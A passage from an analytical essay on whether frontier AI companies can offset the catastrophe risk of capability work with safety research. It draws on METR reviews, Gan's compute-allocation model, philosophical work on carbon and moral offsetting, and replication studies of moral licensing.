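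This is good news about the current danger, but it gives little support to a claim that *m* is large, because the reassuring verdict depends on the model being likely to fail, and the company's capability research makes failure less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall risk is 0.1%, and it is that low almost entirely because the model would probably fail. If better capabilities raise its chance of success to 20%, the risk becomes 2%. Safety work would then have to cut the chance of an attempt from 10% to 0.5%, a twentyfold improvement, just to return the risk to 0.1%.

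METR had reached a similar verdict in May about a different danger, that a model might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe, because separate evidence suggested that the model couldn't automate this work. But it found Anthropic's own case inadequate. The company relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

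By November the margin looked smaller. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure. This matters because a company that relies on its models' limits for safety needs to know what those limits are.

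### Gan's model of where safety computing comes from

The break-even ratio treats every unit of safety computing alike, whatever the company would otherwise have done with it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a more realistic calculation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single company that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers, with shares of 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

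Capability research speeds up as computing grows and as better AI models help with the work. Its pace is proportional to the square root of the computing it receives, so halving its share cuts the pace by about 29%. Because total computing doubles every six months in the model, a company that halved this share would finish only 4.1 months later.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that lowers all later danger. Half of the normal learning happens without any dedicated computing, for example through studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

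learning rate, relative to normal = ½ + ½√(safety share / 5%)

Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, whereas in the break-even calculation, twice as much safety computing removes twice as much risk.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan expresses it as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet:

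hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

State risk grows with every month that a model of a given capability exists, because the model has repeated chances to do harm. Step risk comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. A slower company takes the same steps but spends more months exposed at each level, so slowing down is safer only if the extra safety knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

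Adding up the hazard over the period gives a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The two numbers differ because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies the same model to further questions, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year, which produces a cumulative hazard of 0.12 but a probability of about 11%.

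Computing for extra safety work has to come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, and customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow. Near Gan's baseline solution, a unit of safety computing removes 25% more hazard when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers, so slowing down reduces risk on balance in this model.

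Taking computing from capability research also delays whatever benefits the finished technology would bring, so Gan compares the hazard removed for each unit of lost service. If customers could immediately use all the computing freed when capability research ends, taking computing from them removes 0.084 of hazard per unit, and taking it from research removes 0.062. If customers could use none of the freed computing, taking it from research removes 0.111 and becomes the better choice. Research is also the better source if it uses more than about 64% of computing at the start. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, taking computing from capability research removes more hazard per unit of lost service, whether or not customers could use the freed computing.

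A company that promises to triple its safety computing can therefore reduce risk by different amounts, depending on where it gets the chips. If it takes them from serving customers, *m* rises and *a* stays the same. If it takes them from capability research, *m* rises by more, because each new danger arrives later, when researchers know more about safety.

### What Gan's results assume

In the main case, Gan lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, equal to about 2.1 months of average service. At a constant rate, this would raise safety's share of computing from 5% to 14.77% and reduce the customers' share to about 35%. Using more of the safety computing early works better, because knowledge acquired early reduces risk from then on. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%,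 it falls to 14%.

The 24-point and 11-point drops come from nearly the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard, which falls by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The model gives a rough estimate of the fraction of the danger that the extra safety work removes. The size of the drop in percentage points also depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with, which Gan takes as given.

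The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan warns that the results describe a conditional scenario and are not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In the same example, the AI Futures Project judged that the probability would fall to 40% if companies had to make a convincing case for safety before proceeding. Gan models that requirement as an initial 12-month pause during which computing does not grow, and sets the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same model, makes the same choice and labels it a modelling assumption.

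The choice makes safety research very effective. A year of it at the ordinary 5% share cuts all later hazard by about 64%. With the constant 14.77% share, hazard at the end of the 18 months is about 43% lower than at full speed. If safety research were half as productive, that reduction would be about 24%. So the model can't be evidence that safety research works, because the productivity of that research is one of the model's inputs.

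Gan's results about funding and timing are better supported, since they follow from the structure of the problem and Gan tested them under many inputs. Doing safety work early, with resources taken from customer services, came within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also slowed capability research. Changing how the hazard builds up or how computing grows had much less effect on where the resources should come from than changing the loss from delay or how customers value services. But these results assume that a regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the division, that safety knowledge keeps its value as models become more capable, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

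A company couldn't use the main results to show that its safety work removes as much risk as its capability work adds. The model counts no risk of catastrophe from any source other than the company, so without the company's capability work the probability of catastrophe would be zero. Even with the extra safety work, the company adds 51 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. The model also leaves out the race to the top, because it contains no rivals to copy the company. It represents the less careful rival only as a 12-month limit on how far the company may fall behind.

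That limit is generous compared with CA23's estimate that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead. If Gan's learning formula still holds when a company puts all its computing into safety, one month of doing so would produce as much learning as about 2.7 ordinary months and cut later hazard by about a fifth. Moving computing from customers to safety doesn't use up the lead, because capability research continues at the same pace. A company that doubts it will have time to pause later could start moving that computing now, although the lost revenue might leave it with fewer chips to divide. Gan's model doesn't include this effect.

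## Judging whether a benefit can cancel a risk imposed on others

Even if a company's safety work removed as much risk as its capability work added, the company might still have wronged people by exposing them to danger. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefit of the safety work, to those people or to others, can cancel that wrong. They have developed most of their arguments by discussing carbon offsets, which travellers buy to make up for the greenhouse gases from their flights.

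### The case for trading

Consequentialists have the simplest argument for trading. They judge acts only by their outcomes, so they can assess a harmful act together with the good deed that makes up for it. Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, gives the example of a diner who thinks it wrong to eat steak because buying it encourages farmers to raise more cattle in bad conditions. The diner eats the steak, which does 10 units of expected harm, and gives an animal charity $50 that would otherwise have gone on new shoes. The gift does 50 units of good. The world is then 40 units better than if the diner had done neither, so it is hard to see why a consequentialist should forbid the trade. The gift doesn't have to help animals, since $30 to a charity for people would serve just as well if it did the same amount of good.

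The obvious reply is that the diner could skip the steak and donate anyway. Askell, who later went to work at Anthropic, answers that the diner wouldn't do that, since only the steak prompts the gift. "Actualists" compare what a person would do, while "possibilists" compare everything the person could do. Askell finds the possibilist position implausible, and adds that a vegetarian who gives nothing would also violate a duty to bring about the best possible world. But the actualist answer is awkward when the agent's own reluctance limits the options, because a company could then justify building a dangerous model by saying it would otherwise do no safety research.

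The argument also seems to allow theft or torture if a large enough gift makes up for it. Askell gives three reasons why serious wrongs are hard to offset in practice. The worse the act, the less likely it is that committing it and making up for it is the best realistic option. A society that accepted wrongs as long as they were offset would lose valuable norms. And people who get into the habit of offsetting will probably do more harm over their lives than people who try to behave well. Askell concludes that people may at best offset trivial wrongs, but is troubled that all three reasons depend on how the world happens to be. If none of them applied in some unusual case, the consequentialist would have to approve of a terrible act that was sufficiently offset.

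### What counts as an offset

Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, describes Jeff, who calculates that a year of eating meat does as much harm to animals as a $200 donation would prevent. He eats the meat and donates an extra $200. Foerster calls this a moral offset because it meets three conditions: eating the meat still does harm despite the donation, Jeff could have donated without eating it, and he donates to make up for eating it.

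The condition that Jeff could have done the good deed without the harm excludes emergencies. If someone can reach five people in danger only by stepping on a bystander's foot, the rescue justifies doing so. A frontier company may see itself in this position. If it can do essential safety research only on the most capable models, it doesn't need a ledger to justify building them, but it does need to show that the research requires everything it does. A laboratory can study a model without selling it to millions of people, so the company would have to argue that it also needs the revenue. It would also have to argue that it couldn't do the research nearly as well with a smaller model or a later one.

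Foerster then separates the wrongness of eating meat from the blame Jeff deserves for it, since he might hope to cancel either. Whether the donation makes the meal permissible depends on the moral theory. Actualist consequentialists can say that it does, but possibilists must disagree. Followers of Kant, who forbid treating anyone merely as a means, will mostly say no, because treating one person well doesn't change how Jeff treated another. The theory most favourable to Vincent, Klockars's fence, is that all that matters is whether a person does enough good over a whole life. Foerster knew of no philosopher who had explicitly stated it.

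Blame is easier to offset, but the motive matters. On the account of praise Foerster uses, people deserve credit to the extent that they act for the reasons that make the act good. Jeff earns little credit if he only wants a clean record, and more if he cares about animals. A partly selfish motive can still earn enough credit to offset blame when the deed is great. Foerster thinks that giving a kidney to a stranger is so good that even 5% of the usual praise would probably outweigh the blame for eating meat. A company that publishes safety research partly for its reputation can therefore deserve some credit too. That credit improves our opinion of the company but doesn't settle whether it may impose the risk.

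### Removing a risk and forestalling somebody else's

Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when it is acceptable to combine a risky act with a protective one. A traveller can offset a flight by paying for trees that take carbon dioxide out of the air ("sequestering") or for efficient stoves so that other people burn less fuel ("forestalling"). Barry and Cullity argue that even if the two payments leave the same amount of gas in the atmosphere, sequestering can remove the objection that the traveller puts others at risk, while forestalling generally can't.

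Barry and Cullity's defence of sequestering in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* (2022) depends on what it means to impose a risk. They imagine a lottery that decides who will suffer some harm. Shaking the bag of numbered balls just before the draw probably changes who suffers, but it imposes no risk because it doesn't change anyone's chances. They say the same of a traveller who emits carbon and removes enough of it at the right times. The weather will harm different people as a result, but given what the traveller could have known, these actions made nobody more likely to suffer.

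Barry and Cullity apply the same test to boaters whose engines pollute a river. Meg runs a toxin extractor while boating, so the people downstream face the same danger as if she had stayed at home. Greg pollutes the same river but runs his extractor in another one. He has made one town's prospects worse and another's better, and it is not clear how he could justify that to the first town.

In the example against forestalling, a boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip and then goes boating himself. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, restates the case so that each trip releases 100 units of toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death. The river ends up as toxic as if Ned had gone and the boater had stayed home. But Barry and Cullity measure the boater's effect against a baseline in which neither man goes out, so they hold that he has added 100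 units and can't claim Ned's cancelled trip as a credit. He also can't offset his trip with a cleanup he already owed, such as removing 100 units that the town has paid him to remove.

These baselines rest largely on intuitions about cases, and not everyone trusts those intuitions. Chappell's *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (2020) describes a polluter who pays her neighbour to dispose of his waste cleanly, then dumps her own and ruins a farm. Chappell considers it a serious mistake to hold the polluter alone responsible, tempting as that is.

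### Paying for a careless neighbour

Berkey agrees that the boater shouldn't take Ned's place, but explains the wrong differently. The boater is exploiting Ned's bad intentions to get permission for something that nobody may otherwise do. To show why the explanation matters, Berkey supposes that the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin and that the boater, who is determined to go out, has three ways to make up for it:

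| What the boater does | Cost | Toxin in the river afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 units, while Ned also goes boating | $100 | 1,100 units |
| Pays Ned to stay at home | $50 | 1,100 units |
| Pays Ned to stay at home and removes 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units |

Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first option and forbids the last, although the last costs the boater the same and is better for everyone downstream. Berkey is right that this is hard to accept. He proposes that the boater should spend at least what it would cost to remove the risk directly, in whatever way reduces the total danger most, even if some of the money goes to Ned. If nobody can remove the toxin, paying Ned doesn't make the trip permissible.

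Berkey applies this to carbon offsets. They are cheap partly because most people who should buy them don't, which leaves the cheapest ones for those who do. Berkey concludes that people who emit for pleasure should pay what an offset would cost if everyone who should buy offsets did, which is far more than the advertised price.

Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, thinks that even Meg acts wrongly. He imagines someone who recklessly fires a gun beside a crowd to see how it works. A switch on the gun dissolves bullets that other people have already fired, and saves one person for each person the shooter kills. Hill argues that, by the reasoning that clears Meg, the shooter has imposed no excessive risk. But the shooter should clearly have flipped the switch without firing. Hill thinks the same applies to boating, because its pleasure is trivial and can be found elsewhere, and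 anyone who can save a life by flipping a switch ought to do so anyway.

Hill thinks his own lifetime carbon emissions are permissible even without offsets, because avoiding them would mean giving up much of what matters in his life, and by one estimate they shorten other people's lives by only six months in total. A frontier AI company could likewise argue that developing new medicines is not a trivial purpose. But its expected harm may be vastly greater. If a model added a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 800,000.

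### The dilemma for anyone who allows offsets

John, Askell and Wilkinson (2024), in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, reject all ordinary carbon offsets, including tree planting. They compare Nikita, who flies from London to Thailand on holiday and pays to have trees planted, with Marvin, who enjoys arson. Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries that prevents at least as many deaths, and nobody thinks the payment excuses him.

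Defenders of offsets say that Nikita's trees stop her emissions from harming anyone, whereas Marvin's victims are dead. John and colleagues reply that because weather is chaotic, emissions over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo in June set off different sequences of storms and droughts. Nikita, like Marvin, therefore causes the deaths of some people who would otherwise have lived and saves others who would have died.

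The comparison isn't perfect. Marvin could simply leave everyone alone, but as Baras (2024), in *Carbon Offsetting*, points out, even someone who emitted nothing and only removed carbon would change whom the weather harms. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, similarly argues that offsets probably do shift harms from some people to others, but that this need not be unjust and nobody can avoid doing it. John and colleagues have a more general argument, however, which doesn't depend on the weather:

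1. Assume that there is at least one wrong act that a person can make permissible by protecting other people from a similar harm.
2. Wrongs form a smooth scale. Between a minor wrong and a much worse one there is always another in between, and the ranking is consistent: if arson is worse than assault and assault is worse than theft, then arson is worse than theft.
3. If a good deed can make one wrong permissible, then some good deed, perhaps a larger one, can do the same for a wrong that is only negligibly worse.
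4. By repeating that step, one can climb from the minor wrong to Marvin's arson and beyond it to genocide.
5. But no good deed could make some of those acts permissible.

The last two statements contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Someone who keeps the first assumption can accept that a large enough gift excuses murder, which John and colleagues regard as absurd. Or they can deny the third, and say that at some point no gift can excuse a slightly worse harm. Then a $10,000 donation to a workplace safety group might excuse breaking a colleague's arm, while millions of dollars couldn't excuse breaking it very slightly worse. John and colleagues think it more plausible to reject the first assumption. In their view, Nikita's flight is wrong however much she pays, although she should still pay.

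One objection is that wrongs don't lie on a continuous scale, and that killing belongs to a separate category that no gift can offset. John and colleagues answer with a series of acts in which the chance of killing someone rises gradually from zero to certainty. The acts get steadily worse, with no gap where the separate category could begin. This answer matters especially for AI, because AI companies impose a chance of catastrophe on the public. Anyone who says that good deeds can offset ordinary risks but never catastrophic ones has to name the probability at which offsetting stops.

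A more promising reply is to let the required gift grow without limit. If wrongs are scored from 0 to 100, a wrong of seriousness *w* could require a gift of *w*/(50 − *w*) units. A wrong of 25 then requires 1 unit, a wrong of 40 requires 4, a wrong of 49 requires 49 and a wrong of 49.9 requires 499. At 50 or above, no gift is enough. This theory still has a sharp line, so it breaks the third assumption, but crossing the line makes little practical difference because a wrong just below it already requires a gift larger than anyone could give. That is much easier to believe than the example of the broken arm, but it doesn't help a company much, because a substantial risk to everyone alive would lie near the line or beyond it.

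### Reducing the very same harm

Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, offers a different way to draw the line. In one example, a villain's machine is about to give an innocent person an electric shock, which will hurt more if there is more weight on the machine's scale. The scale holds seven one-pound weights. A bystander who prefers blue weights to red ones puts a red weight on and takes a blue one off. The victim gets the same shock they would have gotten anyway, and the bystander seems to have done nothing wrong.

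Deigan argues that the bystander has still done harm, because the red weight remains on the scale and makes the shock worse, though most people would say that taking off the blue weight prevented the harm. In Deigan's view, the bystander may do this harm because their net contribution to the shock is zero. Deigan proposes replacing the familiar rule against doing harm with a rule against making a positive net contribution to any harm. Suppose instead that the bystander stops the villain and then gives the victim an equal shock from another machine. Deigan thinks this is wrong even though the victim is no worse off than before, because the bystander is responsible for the whole of a new harm.

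A theory like this escapes the dilemma because whether a good deed can offset a wrong depends on whether it reduces the same harm that the wrong increases, not on how serious the wrong is. Marvin fails this test because no other fire was threatening the family, and someone who commits a petty wrong and helps a stranger fails it too. Deigan admits to having no full explanation of why it should matter so much whether the harm is the same one, when two shocks could feel exactly alike. That gap matters, but the rule gives sensible answers in more cases than its rivals do, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much good would offset a murder.

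### Three good deeds by an AI company

None of these arguments was designed for AI companies, so applying them takes some guesswork about which case a company most resembles. The easiest good deed to classify is a company making its own model safer. John and colleagues mention a factory owner who fits a filter to the chimney so that less carbon escapes. This prevents harm rather than making up for it, and is acceptable under every theory discussed here. But the company still has to justify whatever risk remains.

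Publishing research that makes rivals safer is harder to judge, because it could resemble either Meg's extractor or the payment to Ned. If a rival has already released a dangerous model and the research lets people repair it, the company is removing an existing danger, as Meg's extractor does. If the research persuades the rival to take a precaution before release, the company is preventing a risk that the rival shouldn't impose anyway, as the payment to Ned does. Most of the benefit that Amodei expects from a race to the top is this kind of prevention.

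In an invented example, a rival was going to create 5 units of risk, the company's research reduces this to 3, and the company's own models add 2. The total is still 5, so by a simple comparison of totals the company has added no risk. But under Barry and Cullity's rule for forestalling, the baseline is a world in which the rival creates only 3 units, so the company has added 2. Baras also thinks people earn less credit for getting others to do their duty than for reducing a harm themselves, though he calls such projects well worth supporting.

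Berkey's rule seems the fairest for this case. It lets a company count its influence on rivals, so it doesn't discourage the cheapest way to make everyone safer, but it doesn't let the company spend less because its rivals are reckless. The company must spend at least as much on safety as it would cost to remove its own added risk directly. It could roughly estimate that cost for some dangers, such as computer viruses or engineered diseases, because better defences would reduce the risk whoever created it. For the danger of losing control of a very capable AI system, nobody yet knows of anything like a toxin extractor. If none exists at any price, Berkey's rule implies that improving rivals' habits can't justify adding to that danger.

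Charity is the weakest of the three offsets, even when it does the most good. A company that endangers the public and pays for malaria treatment is in Greg's position or worse, because it helps different people with a different problem. Barry and Cullity say that someone who could have removed a serious risk cannot justify that risk by spending the same money on other good causes. Grants to independent researchers who study AI risk belong with published safety research rather than charity.

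It may still be right to give money to charity instead of using it to remove a risk one has imposed. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, imagines Jennifer, whose pleasure drives spread a cancer-causing gas through a rich neighbourhood. She could remove the gas for $1,000, but the same money would do much more good in a poor neighbourhood or at a malaria charity. Berkey thinks she has no stronger reason to spend it on the rich residents, because they remain unfairly well off even after she exposed them to the gas. But he also thinks she wronged them and probably owes them an apology. A company could likewise have excellent reasons to fund medicine before another safety project and still have no excuse for the risk it imposes.

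### When the risk falls on everyone

The objection to Greg is that he protects one town while putting another at risk. An AI company can reply that its situation is more like Meg's, because the people it puts at risk are the same people it protects. If its models raise everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point and its research lowers that chance by the same amount, nobody is worse off.

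The reply is strongest for the worst catastrophe, human extinction. The objection to a many-party ledger is that the losers and the winners are different people. When a storm changes course, for example, one family dies and another lives, so the victims can complain that they died for somebody else's safety. The objection loses much of its force for extinction, which would kill everyone and so favour no group over another.

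John and colleagues test this kind of reply with a mercenary, Carolina. She fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians half a minute later. Then she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, without knowing who will put it on. The vest lowers each person's chance of death by as much as the bullets raised it. She still acts wrongly, and John and colleagues say this would be true even if the crowd contained ten billion people.

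Carolina's conduct is so appalling partly because she is trying to kill people, which no AI company is doing. But Hill's reckless shooter isn't trying to kill anyone, and we judge that conduct much the same way. Both could have protected the crowd without shooting. Overlap between the people endangered and the people protected answers Greg's critics, but it doesn't show that the company had to create the danger to provide the protection.

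The people who benefit and the people who bear the risk also overlap only partly for any harm short of extinction. A sick person of seventy may gain more from faster medical research than they lose from a small added risk of catastrophe, while a healthy child with eighty years ahead may lose more than they gain. The average effect can be zero even when some people gain and others lose.

### Consent

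Many trades that look wrong when one person imposes them are harmless when both sides agree. In another of Askell's examples, someone has to work and breaks a promise to attend a friend's game, then offers dinner instead. If the friend would rather have the dinner, both are better off. The friend can also refuse the offer, an option the public doesn't have when an AI company imposes a risk on them.

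Consent matters less when an offset acts on exactly the same harm. Deigan thinks the bystander may swap equal weights even if the victim objects, since the shock doesn't change. But suppose one scale controls how strong the shock is and another controls how long it lasts. Deigan thinks moving weights between them without the victim's permission is wrong, even if the longer, weaker shock is no worse overall. AI companies often make the second kind of trade. A safety method might make models less useful to terrorists without reducing the risk of losing control of the models, and more capable models might increase that risk. Even if the total risk stayed the same, people would face a different mix of risks that nobody had asked them to accept.

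People also differ in how much uncertainty they will tolerate. Baras discusses an argument by the philosopher Lara Buchak that it can be rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and that it is unfair to gamble with other people's lives as if those people didn't give them extra weight. On this view, an expected balance of zero isn't enough, so a company that is fairly sure it is speeding up AI, but only hopes that its safety research will work, would need its expected benefit to exceed its expected harm. Baras says that buying extra offsets could in principle solve such a problem, but he isn't sure about every consequence of Buchak's view. For example, he has no clear intuition about a machine with a 51% chance of removing some greenhouse gas and a 49% chance of adding the same amount.

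Companies can't treat the public's lack of protest as agreement. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, an article published by the Cato Institute, argues that when an industrial danger appears where people already live, saying they accepted it assumes "a deliberate choice that never took place". Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has likewise made no choice about the risk from its successors. A law limiting that risk would come closer to consent than a company's own judgment, though no country's legislature can consent for the rest of the world.

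### Losses that nobody can reverse

If someone breaks a neighbour's foot by dropping a brick on it, they can pay the hospital bill and help around the house. This doesn't make the act right, but it gives something back to the person they hurt. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate, so the good deed has to come beforehand and has to work.

Carbon offsets usually take effect a little after the emissions, but for climate change this delay may not matter much. Barry and Cullity start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Because the carbon stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, offsetting it a year late leaves only about a thousandth of the harm, or roughly four hours of life, which is less than the expected harm from a lifetime of driving.

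The calculation works because each year's harm is a small part of the total. It would badly understate the harm of delay for a company that builds a dangerous model now and expects to make it safe a year later. If the model caused an irreversible catastrophe in between, the safety research would save nobody. The same is true of a plan to race ahead and then use the lead for safety research.

An offset can also stop working before the harm ends. Baras notes that burning fossil fuel releases carbon that would otherwise have stayed underground for 100 to 200 million years on average, while the trees that absorb it return most of it to the air within about a century. Safety research may have a similar weakness. A discovery that makes AI more capable remains available to every later developer, but a safeguard for this year's models may fail on next year's. A company that wants to claim a lasting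 offset would have to keep renewing its safety work.

### What a company owes after breaking even

Hill describes a choice between three buttons. The first gives the person who presses it as much pleasure as a martini. The second gives the same pleasure but causes one expected cancer death in a neighbouring town. The third prevents one expected death there, and the person can press it along with either of the others. Pressing the second and third together causes no net expected deaths, but that doesn't justify pressing the second, because pressing the first and third would give the same pleasure and prevent one expected death.

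A frontier company rarely has such a clean choice, since a safer course usually takes more money or time. But the example still shows why a positive balance doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable. If another month of testing would remove a substantial risk at a modest cost, the company should do the testing, however much good it has already done. Its past research doesn't make the remaining danger smaller or harder to avoid. Barry and Cullity, who defend some offsets, similarly concede that someone who flies for fun and offsets the flight still has to explain why they didn't find a less polluting way to enjoy themselves and give the money they saved to people who needed it.

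The duty to make amends also survives if offsetting fails. John and colleagues think that Nikita shouldn't fly, but that once she has flown she may well be obliged to pay for the trees. They suspect that offsets seem to work because people notice that they ought to pay and mistakenly conclude that paying makes the flight all right. A company that shouldn't have built a model therefore has more reason to pay for safety research, and criticism that the research is inadequate gives it no reason to stop paying.

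No company will do everything it ought to. For people in that position, Foerster suggests what he calls moral triage. They should list what they owe and start with whatever achieves the most for the least effort, so that they get as much done as possible before their willingness runs out. A company might first fix a dangerous security flaw at little cost, then start an expensive research programme. It would leave its unfinished duties on the list, unlike someone who keeps a ledger.

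## Checking whether moral credit leads to worse conduct

Keeping a moral ledger can do harm even if the sums are right, because people who feel they have moral credit may find it easier to do something bad. Psychologists call this moral licensing. It is a claim about cause and effect, separate from whether the ledger is a good argument, and psychologists have tested it in more than a hundred experiments.

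If moral licensing were strong, a company's safety programme would add back some of the risk it removed. A programme that removed 3 points of risk but made managers comfortable enough to take on 1 extra point would reduce risk by only 2 points overall.

### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms by which good deeds could lead to worse conduct. In the first, a good deed earns credits that the person later uses to excuse a bad act. The person knows the act is bad but feels that the good deed makes up for it. In the second, the good deed works as a credential. It is evidence of the person's character, which changes how they and others interpret the later act. A manager who has promoted several women may turn down another without anyone, including the manager, suspecting sexism.

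The difference would matter to a committee deciding whether to release an AI model without the last week of testing. Members who rely on credits would see skipping the week as a lapse, but a small one compared with all the company's safety research. Members who rely on credentials might not see a lapse at all, because they would assume that a company that cares so much about safety has a good reason to skip the week.

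Credentials are the more worrying possibility for a company with a strong reputation for safety. Unlike credits, which are closer to the fence's excuse, credentials don't run out, so they could make any number of doubtful decisions look acceptable, provided each is ambiguous enough to have an innocent explanation.

### The first experiments

*Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three experiments. In the first, people who had been able to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In the second, participants first chose someone for a job that suited no particular group. Those who could pick a woman or an African American were then more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job stereotypically suited to the majority. In the third, people with established credentials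 were more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion, even to an audience that didn't know about the credentials. Since they couldn't have been relying on the audience's good opinion, they had apparently reassured themselves.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated that people in the licensing group behaved worse than controls by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = 0.31). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who has just done good would behave worse than a randomly chosen control about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is small for one decision but could add up for an organization that makes thousands.

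The same figures give reason to suspect that some failed studies are missing from the record. The studies had 81 participants on average. With participants split into two equal groups, a study of that size would detect an effect of 0.31 only about 28% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, so most studies in a complete record should have found no significant effect. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, as one would expect if researchers and journals were leaving out the studies that failed.

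Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this bias in two ways. One method uses the relation between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and it gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts for the missing studies, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high, but both are much smaller than 0.31.

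### Running the experiments again

Statistical corrections can only estimate the influence of missing studies, so new experiments are better evidence. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans, after having their plan reviewed. When participants chose between ethnic groups, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants the researchers included. When they chose between men and women, it was between −0.50 and −0.38, a sizeable effect in the direction opposite to the one predicted. An earlier project across many laboratories, Many Labs 3, did reproduce Monin and Miller's finding, but with a smaller effect.

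A broader test avoided the problem of researchers choosing which famous result to attack. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, began with 224 articles, found about 110 experiments that they could run online, and drew a sample at random. They registered their methods in advance and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original researchers had. The sample yielded 25 findings:

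| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (good deeds led to worse conduct) | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good deeds led to better conduct) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% consists of two findings, one of them only marginally significant. Donnelly and colleagues calculated that the typical original study had an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found in their replication. They say the effects may be real but smaller than first reported, or many of the original findings may have been false.

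A third explanation is less damaging to the theory. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues suspected that people license themselves mainly in front of others, because a good reputation protects them from harsh judgment. Online participants sit alone, so they would show little licensing even if the effect were real. The researchers combined 115 experiments, which had 21,770 participants in total, and found an effect of 0.65 when somebody could see what participants did and 0.13 when nobody could. Correcting for publication bias lowered these figures to 0.51 and about zero.

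This would explain why the online replications failed, but the evidence for it is limited. The estimate for observed participants comes from 11 results and 546 people, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.79. The experiments with observers may also have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded. The explanation also doesn't fit well with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which the audience didn't know about the participants' good deeds.

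Rotella and colleagues' data don't favour the credentials explanation either. If good deeds work by changing how a later act looks, their effect should be strongest when that act is ambiguous, but licensing was no stronger for ambiguous acts than for unambiguous ones. The test was weak because the researchers judged the ambiguity themselves, and participants may have judged it differently.

Moral licensing therefore looks close to zero when nobody is watching, and possibly moderate when somebody is. The moderate effect may apply to frontier AI companies, which make many of their decisions in front of employees, journalists and regulators. But an observer in a laboratory study has seen the participant do one good deed and knows little else about them. A company's observers include critics who keep track of its conduct, so it may get much less leniency for its good deeds.

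### When one good deed leads to another

Consistency was the more common of the two effects in the replications by Donnelly and colleagues, and people who want to see themselves as good have an obvious reason to keep behaving well. In their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2016) concluded that people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how a good deed expresses their values, and to license themselves to behave worse when they think concretely about the deed itself. Donnelly and colleagues list other conditions proposed in the literature. A good deed that required a sacrifice should encourage more good deeds, while one that required none should license a lapse. People should also be more likely to lapse if they see the deed as progress towards a goal than if they see it as a commitment to that goal.

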